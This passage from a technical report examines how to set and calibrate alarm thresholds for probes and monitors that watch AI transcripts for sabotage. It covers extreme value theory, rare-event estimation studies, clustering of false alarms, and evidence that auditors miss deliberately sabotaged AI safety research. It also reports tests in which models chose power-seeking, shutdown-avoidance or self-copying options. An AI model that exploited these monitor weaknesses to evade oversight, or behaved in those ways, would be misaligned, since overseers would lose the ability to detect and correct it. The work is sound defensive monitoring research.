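*EAGLE* (Peng, Huang and Choi, 2026) uses extreme value theory to find defects in photographs of manufactured products. It scores each patch of an image by how much it differs from patches of normal products, and the image's score is the highest patch score. Because the image's score is a maximum, *EAGLE* fits the distribution from the first theorem to the scores of normal images. It then sets the detection threshold at the score that 2% of normal images should exceed.

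Peng and colleagues also tried a cruder threshold, the average score plus three standard deviations. On one collection of images, accuracy was 93.1% with the crude threshold and 92.9% with the fitted one. On another, it was 88.3% and 87.8%. At a target of 2%, a few hundred normal images already include several above the threshold, so the theory could add little. On two other collections, where the scores didn't follow the expected distribution, the system's accuracy was 53% and 55%, barely better than guessing. They also caution that the threshold can become unreliable if new images differ from the training images in viewpoint, color or the number of objects.

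In *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, Junike and Oesting (2025) test more directly how far the theory can extrapolate. They trained a neural network to predict the price of a financial contract and studied its largest errors. The errors are bounded because the true price and the network's prediction vary continuously over a limited range of inputs. This means ξ can't be positive, so they designed a variant of the Hill estimator that always gives a negative value.

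They drew 100 test sets of 100,000 cases each and fitted the 270 largest errors in each set. They then checked the results against all 10 million cases combined. The estimates were accurate for errors with exceedance probabilities between 0.25% and 0.01%, but unreliable for rarer ones, because the upper limit of the errors was hard to estimate.

About ten cases in each test set have errors above the 99.99th percentile. The developer in the running example could estimate a quantile like that from the tenth-largest score, without extreme value theory. So in this experiment, the method became unreliable before it extrapolated beyond the sample, even though the researchers knew the sign of ξ in advance.

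### Whether to extrapolate

A developer may need a threshold that one benign token in a million exceeds, but have only 10,000 scores. Setting the threshold at the largest score would flag one benign token in 10,000 on average, 100 times the target rate. Setting it several standard deviations above the mean is also extrapolation, and it assumes the scores are normally distributed, which the developer may not notice. Peaks over threshold at least makes its assumption explicit, and it bases the estimate on the highest scores instead of the middle of the distribution.

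Medical testing provides evidence that extrapolation can work over short distances. In the early months of an epidemic, laboratories may have only 50 to 200 blood samples known to be negative, and must use them to choose a cutoff that few negative samples exceed. Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, simulated this 10,000 times using distributions based on COVID-19 antibody tests. For a false-positive rate of 0.5%, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ fixed at zero gave the least biased cutoffs, while methods that assumed normal scores were considerably biased. For a rate of 5%, the ordinary sample quantile was good enough. The longest extrapolation in these simulations was a factor of four, from 50 samples to a one-in-200 quantile, whereas going from 10,000 scores to one in a million is a factor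 of 100.

Pugh and colleagues compared two cutoffs on real data from one antibody test, with a target false-positive rate of 0.5%. The cutoff from the generalized Pareto fit gave false positives on 0.7% of the negative samples and detected 27% of the positive ones. The cutoff that assumed log-normal scores gave false positives on 2.2% of the negative samples and detected 63% of the positive ones. Few negative samples had scores between the two cutoffs, so the researchers had little data for choosing between them, even though choosing the generalized Pareto cutoff more than halved the detection rate.

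The main argument against extrapolation is that confidence in its results depends on a tail shape nobody has observed. Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge this in their work on the reverse of the developer's problem, where the threshold must miss almost no positive cases. They want the miss rate to be well below 1/N, where N is the number of positive cases in the training data. As with certified thresholds, no method can guarantee this from so few cases without an assumption about the tail.

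They prove that a threshold based on extreme value theory can achieve such a rate, provided that the tail approaches its limiting form quickly and that ξ is not positive. They exclude positive values because a heavy tail might push the threshold so far out that the classifier would be useless, but that doesn't show that ξ isn't positive. They also write that the theorem's assumptions are hard, and sometimes impossible, to verify in practice, and that the theory should mainly motivate the method. The method did well on several real datasets, but none had more than 500 positive cases, which is too few to confirm an error rate far below one in 500.

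An extrapolated threshold is more defensible if the developer checks it against new data. Suppose the developer assumes ξ is zero and sets the threshold at 8.6. If the assumption is right, another million independent benign scores should include about one above the threshold. If ξ is 0.2, they should include about 54, and the developer will know the threshold is too low.

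## Tests of tail estimation on language models

Researchers have tested several ways of estimating tails on language models, mostly to find out how often a chosen event happens, such as a model giving instructions for a chemical weapon. A developer setting an alarm threshold does the reverse, choosing a rate and looking for the level that scores exceed at that rate. Both tasks depend on the same curve, which shows how likely a score is to exceed each level.

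Studies of rare events can show how well a tail fitted to a small sample predicts the tail of a much larger sample, and whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low. If a method estimates that one score in a million exceeds some level when the true figure is one in 100,000, a detector with its threshold at that level would fire ten times as often as intended. But these studies can't show whether sabotage produces extreme probe scores, because none of them uses a probe to look for sabotage.

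### Forecasts from the ten largest scores

Jones and colleagues tried to predict from a few hundred queries what a model would do over tens of thousands. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response sampled from the model shows the behavior being tested. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 responses, the elicitation probability is 0.0001. A single response shows only whether the behavior occurred that time, but the elicitation probability is informative even when the behavior never appears in the test.

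They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The conversion turns a probability of one in a million into −2.63, 0.01 into −1.53, and 0.5 into 0.37. It keeps the order of the queries and removes the limits at 0 and 1. An upper limit can badly distort a tail fit, as Zhou found with toxicity scores.

The method then assumes that the scores have an exponential tail, which is the case ξ = 0 in the limit theorems. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm falls along a straight line far enough into the tail:

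log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten largest scores by least squares and extended it. One query in n exceeds the score at which S equals 1/n, which is

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

For example, suppose in a test of 1,000 queries the line passes through −2.5 at the top 1% and −2.0 at the top 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast score for 100,000 queries is −1.0. When the scores are converted back to probabilities, the highest elicitation probability rises from about 0.0006 in the test to about 0.07 in deployment. If each tenfold increase added 0.6 instead of 0.5, the forecast probability would be 0.11.

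The argument for a straight line in this score is an analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the model's error tends to fall steadily as the logarithm of the training computation increases. Picking the most effective of n queries is also a form of optimization, so Jones and colleagues expected a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the evidence for it comes from the tests.

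The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions. The researchers computed the probability that each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both) would answer with a specific sentence containing the information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among another 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the small sample, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p is log-normal.

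The tail method was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. Its forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, so given that average, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When predicting 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of its forecasts were within one order of magnitude. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous here than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

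The advantage of using only the tail depended on having enough data. With 100 queries and a target of 10,000, the tail method's average error was 2.15 orders of magnitude, slightly worse than the baseline's 2.10. With 1,000 queries, the tail method's error fell to 1.29, while the baseline's barely changed. The ten largest scores are the top 1% of 1,000 but the top 10% of 100, which may still belong to the body of the distribution.

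Jones and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to the developer's problem. They fixed a level between 0.1 and 0.9 and forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed it. They forecast this exceedance probability only where it was too small for the test to measure directly. To get larger elicitation probabilities, they used the chance that the model would produce one key word of the instructions, given the words before it. The tail method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six. The error of the baseline, a normal fit, grew from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2,000 to 11,000) as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. More data made the normal fit worse because most of the extra scores came from the middle of the distribution.

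The gap between the methods was much wider here than in the forecasts of the highest probability. In a steep tail, a moderate error in the score corresponds to a very large error in how often queries exceed it, and so does a threshold placed slightly too low.

Part of the tail method's error was random. When the researchers averaged forecasts from many small samples, the error halved, to 0.4 orders of magnitude, but a developer with only one reference sample can't do this.

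The researchers also tested misaligned actions. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, a company's standing instructions to a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make it prefer the misaligned option were off by a factor of 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match what it does in open-ended work.

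All of these scores come from output probabilities, not activations, so a straight line that fits the logarithms of a text's probability may not fit a sabotage probe's scores. The researchers also drew the small and large samples from the same set of queries, so the tests don't cover changes in what users ask.

### Estimates from the activations of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, worked directly with activations. They fed random text to a small transformer and asked how often it would rank a given target token as the most likely to come next. They used eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal digits, English words and fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently.

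The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token as a weighted sum of its last activations. It outputs the target token when the target's logit is higher than all the others. This resembles a probe firing, although a probe compares one weighted sum with a fixed threshold instead of with thousands of other sums.

The three models had one, two and four layers and 512 numbers in each activation vector. For each model and kind of text, the researchers generally chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found those probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 (2¹⁶) times, so counting occurrences of a target token would almost always give zero.

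#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, each input that produces the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

P(event) = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1{event occurs on x}

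Suppose a model outputs the target only when a certain word appears, and that word appears in one input in a million. If a researcher draws 1,000 inputs from a distribution that includes the word half the time, about 500 will produce the target. Each of those counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million.

The hard part is finding a good sampling distribution q. Wu and Hilton tried two methods. The first raises the probability of each token according to how much it increases the target's logit on average, treating every position separately. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high target logit, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

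#### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the event. The researchers therefore also tested two methods that don't need such an input. Both fit a distribution to ordinary activations and extend it into the tail.

The simpler method takes the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit, treats it as normally distributed, and estimates the chance that it reaches zero. If the average difference is five standard deviations below zero, the estimate is about 3 in 10 million. The tested version also had constants tuned on tokens whose true probabilities were known.

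Quadratic Logit Decomposition instead makes many artificial activations out of a few real ones. It first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the smallest shift from the average activation that would make the model output the target, and splits each real activation into a part a along that shift and a remainder b. Finally, it combines every a with every b and counts the combinations that would produce the target. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, as many samples as the researchers used to measure the true probabilities.

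For example, suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is large one time in 1,000, independently of the other. A sample of 10,000 activations will probably contain no case of both, but it will contain about ten large values of a and ten of b. Pairing every a with every b gives about 100 successes among 100 million combinations, or one in a million. This estimate is correct only because a and b are independent.

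#### The ranking

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so the researchers first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. The table gives the average losses. Its first row is for guessing the same probability for every token, which is the best that simple counting can do here.

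| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The normal fit barely beat the constant guess, even with its tuned constants. This is direct evidence against setting a threshold for very rare events some number of standard deviations above the mean. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better, but its lead over the constant guess shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. Many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. The researchers concluded that its assumption of independence limited its performance.

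Wu and Hilton nevertheless remained more interested in extrapolating from activations, because searching for inputs can be hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input into a random-looking string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimates on models that behave well in training and badly in deployment. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that the two importance sampling methods were fairly simple and that more advanced ones might have done better. Extrapolation from activations may therefore be further behind importance sampling than the table suggests.

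### Multilevel splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and tokens, but with a new method and a different way of scoring. They pointed out that whitening makes the parts of an activation uncorrelated but not independent.

For example, suppose a and b are each zero on most inputs, and equal to +10 or −10, with random signs, on one input in 1,000. If they are always nonzero on the same inputs, both equal +10 on one input in 4,000. If they are never nonzero on the same input, this never happens. The correlation is zero in both cases, and combining every a with every b gives an estimate of one in 4 million in both, which is 1,000 times too low in the first case and too high in the second. In practice, Quadratic Logit Decomposition mostly gave estimates that were too high, especially for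 the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to heavy tails and outliers in the activations, which whitening doesn't remove.

Their own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target appears when the score reaches zero.

1. Fit a distribution to whitened activations from ordinary inputs, and draw a population of artificial activations from it.
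2. Set a level that some fraction of the population exceeds, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors to restore the population's size.
4. Move the copies around with small random steps that drift toward typical activations, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until the margin reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that passed each level.

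If a tenth of the population passes each round and reaching the target takes six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With a population of 1,000 activations, about 100 pass each round. Direct sampling would need a million activations to produce one success on average.

This approach assumes a shape for the distribution of the activations, though not for the tail of the score. Parulekar and Liu gave each coordinate a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. When they used normal distributions instead, the loss in their tuning runs was typically about five times as high. Their fitted distribution also treats the coordinates as independent, so the method still makes the assumption they criticize, but it makes that assumption explicit and easier to replace. Some of the artificial activations may also not correspond to any text.

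#### How the penalty changes the ranking

The original loss penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates, which favors methods that tend to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore designed a family of losses with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. These losses also stay finite when an estimate is zero, so they don't require using known answers to adjust the estimates first.

When the scoring penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than multilevel splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

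The appropriate penalty depends on the task. When estimating how often a model will sabotage its work, it is usually better to guess too high than too low. The same bias can make a detector miss sabotage, because a developer who overestimates how often benign text reaches a given score will set the alarm threshold too high.

The true probabilities in this benchmark are uncertain too. When the probability is one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four successes, which gives a relative error of about 48%. That error is small compared with the spread of the methods' errors from token to token, which ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

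### Steering larger models toward the event

Other methods from 2026 make rare events more common in larger models, with longer outputs than a single token.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model writes many responses to one prompt at the same time. At intervals, the method groups the unfinished responses by their activations and gives each group about the same number of continuations. It copies responses in small groups, drops some from large ones, and adjusts their weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is right on average with any grouping, but a good grouping makes it less variable. In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and the method estimated the probability of a highly toxic continuation, which was about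 1.24 in 100,000. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Over 40 runs, its estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, but their standard deviation was 2.00 in 100,000, so a single run could be far off. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling, which suggests that the activations contained early signs of whether a story would become toxic.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to the model itself. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, sample from the copy, and weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. They also penalize the copy for moving too far from the original, because otherwise it might learn only one way of producing the event and the estimate would miss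 the rest. They tested events in which a given token appears somewhere in the output, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. For these events, iterative unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use RARETRAP, a form of multilevel splitting that moves toward prompts that cause more of a given behavior. It needs only a model's responses, so it works on commercial models. Using 3,700 evaluations, they estimated that about one prompt in 3,000 makes Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, generate at least 20,000 tokens. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens built from a small model's vocabulary. Building them from a different small model changed some estimates for other models by up to a factor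 of 100. The estimate for Claude therefore applies to these artificial prompts, not to real users' requests.

### Accuracy on small and large models

The best evidence on extrapolating directly from activations comes from models with one to four layers and single-token events. Parulekar and Liu write that nobody has tested whether their results hold at modern scale. Quadratic Logit Decomposition performed worse with four layers than with one, which is a reason for doubt, though three model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

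Yang and colleagues checked estimates for events as rare as one in a billion on two somewhat larger models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. The researchers chose events based on tokens partly because they could calculate the true probabilities. Direct sampling would take about 100 billion outputs to measure the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

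The tests on commercial models don't reach nearly as far into the tail. Jones and colleagues had about 100,000 queries per substance, so they could check forecasts only up to 90,000 queries. They think the line could extend to billions of queries, but they didn't test that. Eshra and colleagues' estimates closely matched direct sampling in the four cases they compared, but they make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

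None of these studies estimated a tail quantile of a probe's benign scores. Importance sampling over inputs would be hard to use here because it requires the probability of each input, and no formula gives the probability of a real user's message. Methods that fit a distribution to activations don't need these probabilities, and a developer could adapt them to a probe's score, but their accuracy on a large model is unknown.

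Until someone tests this, a developer who extrapolates a threshold should allow for the probe firing at least ten times more or less often than intended. Avoiding extrapolation is easier for the developer than it was for these researchers. Certifying a one-in-a-million limit requires running the probe on a few million benign transcripts, which takes far less computation than generating billions of responses.

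## From token scores to alarms, and how many alarms are true

A threshold that one benign token in a thousand exceeds is less strict than it may sound, because people investigate whole transcripts. In the running example, a transcript has 10,000 tokens, so a benign one contains about ten tokens above the threshold on average. If any one of them raises an alarm, and tokens exceed the threshold independently, practically every benign transcript will raise an alarm.

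### Counting alarms by transcript

The alarm unit is the object on which a developer counts one alarm. It might be a token, a response, a transcript, or a whole task, which can include several transcripts if an agent retries after failing. Suppose a unit has n benign tokens, each of which fires with probability p. If the tokens are independent, all n stay below the threshold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

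P(at least one firing) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the developer in the running example raises the threshold until only one benign token in 10,000 exceeds it, 63% of benign transcripts will still trigger an alarm. To hold that share to 1%, only about one benign token in a million can exceed the threshold.

If each token fires with probability p and the tokens aren't independent, the probability that a transcript of n tokens raises an alarm can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 1. Consider 10,000 benign transcripts with 100 million tokens between them, of which 10,000 fire. Every transcript raises an alarm if each contains one firing, but only one does if all the firings are in the same transcript. The rate per token is one in 10,000 in both cases, so *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* warns that testing more tokens can't make up for choosing the wrong unit.

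### Clusters of extreme scores

Real transcripts fall between these extremes because neighboring tokens share most of their context. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes correlations between a transformer's activations at different positions to features that persist through the text. A probe may therefore fire on dozens of tokens in the same passage when a benign transcript discusses sabotage.

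The extremal index, written θ, measures this clustering. It applies to stationary sequences, whose statistical behavior is the same at every position. For a long sequence and a high threshold, *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) defines θ by a relation equivalent to

P(no firing among n tokens) ≈ (1 − p)^(θn)

The maximum score over n tokens behaves like the maximum over θn independent ones. Firings come in clusters that average 1/θ in size, a result that *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) credits to Leadbetter in 1983. In daily temperatures, a cluster of extremes may be a heat wave. If extremes typically come in threes, as in an example from *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021), θ is 1/3.

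Suppose a probe's firings come in clusters of ten, so θ is 0.1. At a rate of one in 10,000 per token, about 9.5% of benign transcripts raise an alarm instead of 63%. Holding that share to 1% requires a rate of about one in 100,000 per token instead of one in a million.

To estimate θ, the developer can run the probe over long benign transcripts and group the firings into clusters. One method divides the text into equal blocks and treats all the firings in a block as one cluster. Another starts a new cluster after a set number of tokens without a firing. If 300 firings form 30 clusters, the estimate is 0.1. But very few tokens exceed a high threshold, which is why *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) describes choosing the threshold as intricate.

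An estimate of θ made at one threshold may also be wrong at a higher one. In a sequence of normally distributed scores whose correlation fades quickly enough with distance, clusters shrink as the threshold rises, and θ approaches 1. A developer who measured θ at the one-in-a-thousand level would then expect too few alarms at the one-in-a-million level. Text may also not be stationary. *Priors in Time* (2025) checks this by comparing each token's activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier, because the pattern of similarity should be the same throughout a stationary sequence.

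Clustering reduces the number of benign transcripts that raise an alarm, but it also makes the threshold harder to estimate. Suppose the developer uses a million tokens from a thousand documents to set a threshold that one token in a thousand exceeds. About 1,000 tokens will be above it. If they were independent, the relative error of the estimated exceedance probability would be about 3%. If they form 50 clusters of 20, the error is about 14%, the same as for 50,000 independent tokens, so the effective sample size is 50,000. It can be even smaller if most of the high scores come from a few documents.

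*Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) describes a method that tests 16,136 overlapping windows of a DNA sequence for a hidden statistical mark. The most extreme results behaved like those of about 840 independent tests. The researchers had divided the permitted error rate by the full number of windows, which is valid however the tests depend on one another but stricter than necessary. False positives were 5 to 10 times rarer than the limit allowed.

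### Calibrating on whole transcripts

The developer can avoid estimating θ by setting the threshold on transcripts instead of tokens. They run the probe on every token of each benign transcript, record only the highest score, and use these maxima as the reference sample. As long as the transcripts are independent, the method for certified thresholds then works as before, no matter how strongly the tokens within a transcript depend on one another.

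Setting the threshold from transcript maximums also takes much less data than setting it from individual tokens. With 10,000 benign transcripts, using the 84th-largest maximum as the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% per transcript, with 95% confidence. Certifying that limit takes at least 299 transcripts, while certifying a limit of one false alarm per million tokens takes about 3 million independent tokens.

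Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrate a monitor on whole outputs in a similar way. After each step of an output, a verifier model gives a safety score, where lower means less safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold. If k of n safe calibration outputs would raise an alarm at some threshold, their simpler method accepts it when

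(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below ε on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, up to nine may raise an alarm. Their stricter method allows fewer because, like a certified threshold, it keeps the rate within the limit with a stated confidence. The binomial formula for certified thresholds would allow four.

They tested both methods on math solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, and on conversations in which a model might give harmful answers. False-alarm rates stayed within the limits. The monitors flagged wrong math solutions about halfway through on average, earlier than a more complex method based on sequential hypothesis tests. How much the monitors caught depended on the verifier. They caught nearly all harmful outputs with a verifier trained for that task, but fewer than 80% on another dataset with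 a general-purpose verifier. These results support calibrating on whole outputs, but the limits were loose, such as 5% or 10%, and none of the scores came from an activation probe.

### Maximum, average or several firings

A monitor can raise an alarm on the highest token score or combine the scores in other ways. To compare these rules, suppose benign token scores are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one kind of sabotage, ten neighboring tokens have a mean score of 5. In another, as in an earlier example, all 10,000 tokens have a mean score of 0.2. The table gives the detection rates for four rules, each of which flags at most 1% of benign transcripts.

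| Rule for raising an alarm | Sabotage in ten tokens | Sabotage spread over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token score | Over 99% | 3% |
| Highest average over a block of 10 tokens | Over 99% | 13% |
| At least 19 tokens above 3.09 | 63% | 55% |
| Average over the transcript | 3% | Over 99% |

The maximum and the average each miss nearly all of the sabotage that the other catches. Counting firings does moderately well on both kinds of sabotage but is very sensitive to clustering. If benign firings occur in clusters of ten instead of independently, the share of benign transcripts with at least 19 firings rises from 0.7% to 26%. The developer should therefore use counts from real benign transcripts to set the number of firings required for an alarm.

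Averaging over a short window is a compromise that suits behavior lasting several tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, train Anthropic's misuse probe on averages over 16 tokens, because one token with a misleadingly high score could otherwise flag a whole exchange. In use, they replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) applies a running average to a probe for reasoning errors. For correct reasoning, the averaged score could rise above the threshold briefly near the start but then settled below it. For faulty reasoning, it stayed above the threshold once the error had appeared. The main tests still score only the last token, because averaging spreads the signal across positions.

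Experiments on real models also give conflicting results about the best rule. Goldberg and colleagues got their best results from the highest-scoring token, but McKenzie and colleagues found that plain and weighted averages beat the maximum on most of their datasets. They suggest this is because whether an interaction is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Using only the last token consistently worked badly.

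Transcript length affects every rule. If 1% of benign transcripts with 10,000 independent tokens raise an alarm under the maximum rule, 9.6% of those with 100,000 tokens will. Kramár and colleagues found a larger increase when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. One probe that used maximum scores flagged 1.9% of short benign prompts and 44% of long ones. A probe that averaged over all tokens flagged 0.5% of the long benign prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The design they selected takes the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens. It flagged 1.2% of the long benign prompts and missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

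Averages cause the opposite problem on short texts, where they vary more. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that a detector of AI-written text with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% flagged 29.4% of human-written passages only ten tokens long. A developer can set separate thresholds for different lengths, but each threshold needs its own reference sample.

An average over the whole transcript also comes too late to stop the behavior. An alarm can have a high AUROC even when it comes this late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms for responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. On two of the models, the rule with the highest AUROC flagged a response only when it reached the length limit, after the loop had used all the available tokens.

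### The share of alarms that are true

Even a low false-positive rate per transcript can produce mostly false alarms if sabotage is rare. Let π be the fraction of transcripts with sabotage, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. True alarms make up a fraction πd of all transcripts and false alarms a fraction (1 − π)f, so

share of alarms that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose ten transcripts in a million contain sabotage, and the detector catches 50% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It will raise five true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.5% of alarms are true. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about five in a million.

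Raising the threshold makes a larger share of alarms true but lets more sabotage go undetected. The next table uses the earlier example with normal distributions, where target scores average three standard deviations above benign ones, and treats each score as the score of a whole transcript. Again, ten transcripts in a million contain sabotage.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
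|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.5 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.4 | 1 | 28% |

At the strictest setting, reviewers would have little work, but the detector would usually miss all ten cases.

Human review doesn't solve this if the reviewers can't recognize sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher carry out AI safety experiments, some honestly and some with deliberate sabotage. AI-assisted auditors had 90 minutes per project to judge whether it contained sabotage. They flagged sabotage, meaning they gave it a probability of at least 50%, in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and in 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. Nearly two-thirds of these flags were correct, but only because about half of the audits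 were of sabotaged projects. If 1% of projects contained sabotage and the error rates stayed the same, just 1.6% of flags would be correct.

Auditors with those error rates would spend about 1,500 hours reviewing the 1,005 alarms from the million transcripts. They would flag about three of the five true alarms and 350 of the false ones, so the share of true alarms would rise only from 0.5% before review to 0.8% among those flagged. Software transcripts may be easier to judge than whole research projects, so these figures are an illustration rather than a forecast.

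The number of alarms can be manageable in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' transcripts over five months. About 1,000 of them, fewer than one in 10,000, raised alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from deliberate tests. No transcript from real use raised an alert of the highest severity. However, the monitor was a language model reading text, not a probe, and the number of alerts doesn't show how much it missed.

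### A cheap filter before a costlier check

A developer can use the probe as a first filter and, before acting on an alarm, run a second check that needs more computation, as McKenzie and colleagues propose. A false alarm from the probe then wastes only computation, so the probe's threshold can be much lower. A lower threshold is also easier to estimate, because a 1% or 5% quantile isn't far into the tail.

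If the two stages make independent errors, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Suppose the probe catches 75% of the sabotage in the same million transcripts, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It sends 7.5 sabotaged transcripts and about 10,000 benign ones to the second stage. If the second stage catches 80% of sabotage with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, six true alarms and about ten false ones remain, so about 38% of the final alarms are true.

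This result depends heavily on the two stages making mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026) models the second stage as repeating the first stage's mistake some fraction of the time and judging independently otherwise. If the second stage repeats 1% of the probe's mistakes, the number of false alarms rises from ten to about 110. If it repeats all of them, it removes no false alarms. Two stages can easily share mistakes. For example, a benign transcript about how to sabotage software could mislead both a probe and a language model.

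The developer therefore has to measure the second stage's false-positive rate on benign transcripts that the probe has already flagged, rather than on ordinary traffic, because the flagged transcripts are likely to be the difficult ones. The first stage also needs a high detection rate, because sabotage that it misses never reaches the second.

The probe in Anthropic's system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the complete system flags 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempts to get harmful answers, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a language-model classifier than the scores of two language-model classifiers agreed with each other. This suggests that the mistakes of a probe and a language model are more independent than those of two language models, but a test on attacks doesn't show whether the probe's false alarms overlap with the language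 model's.

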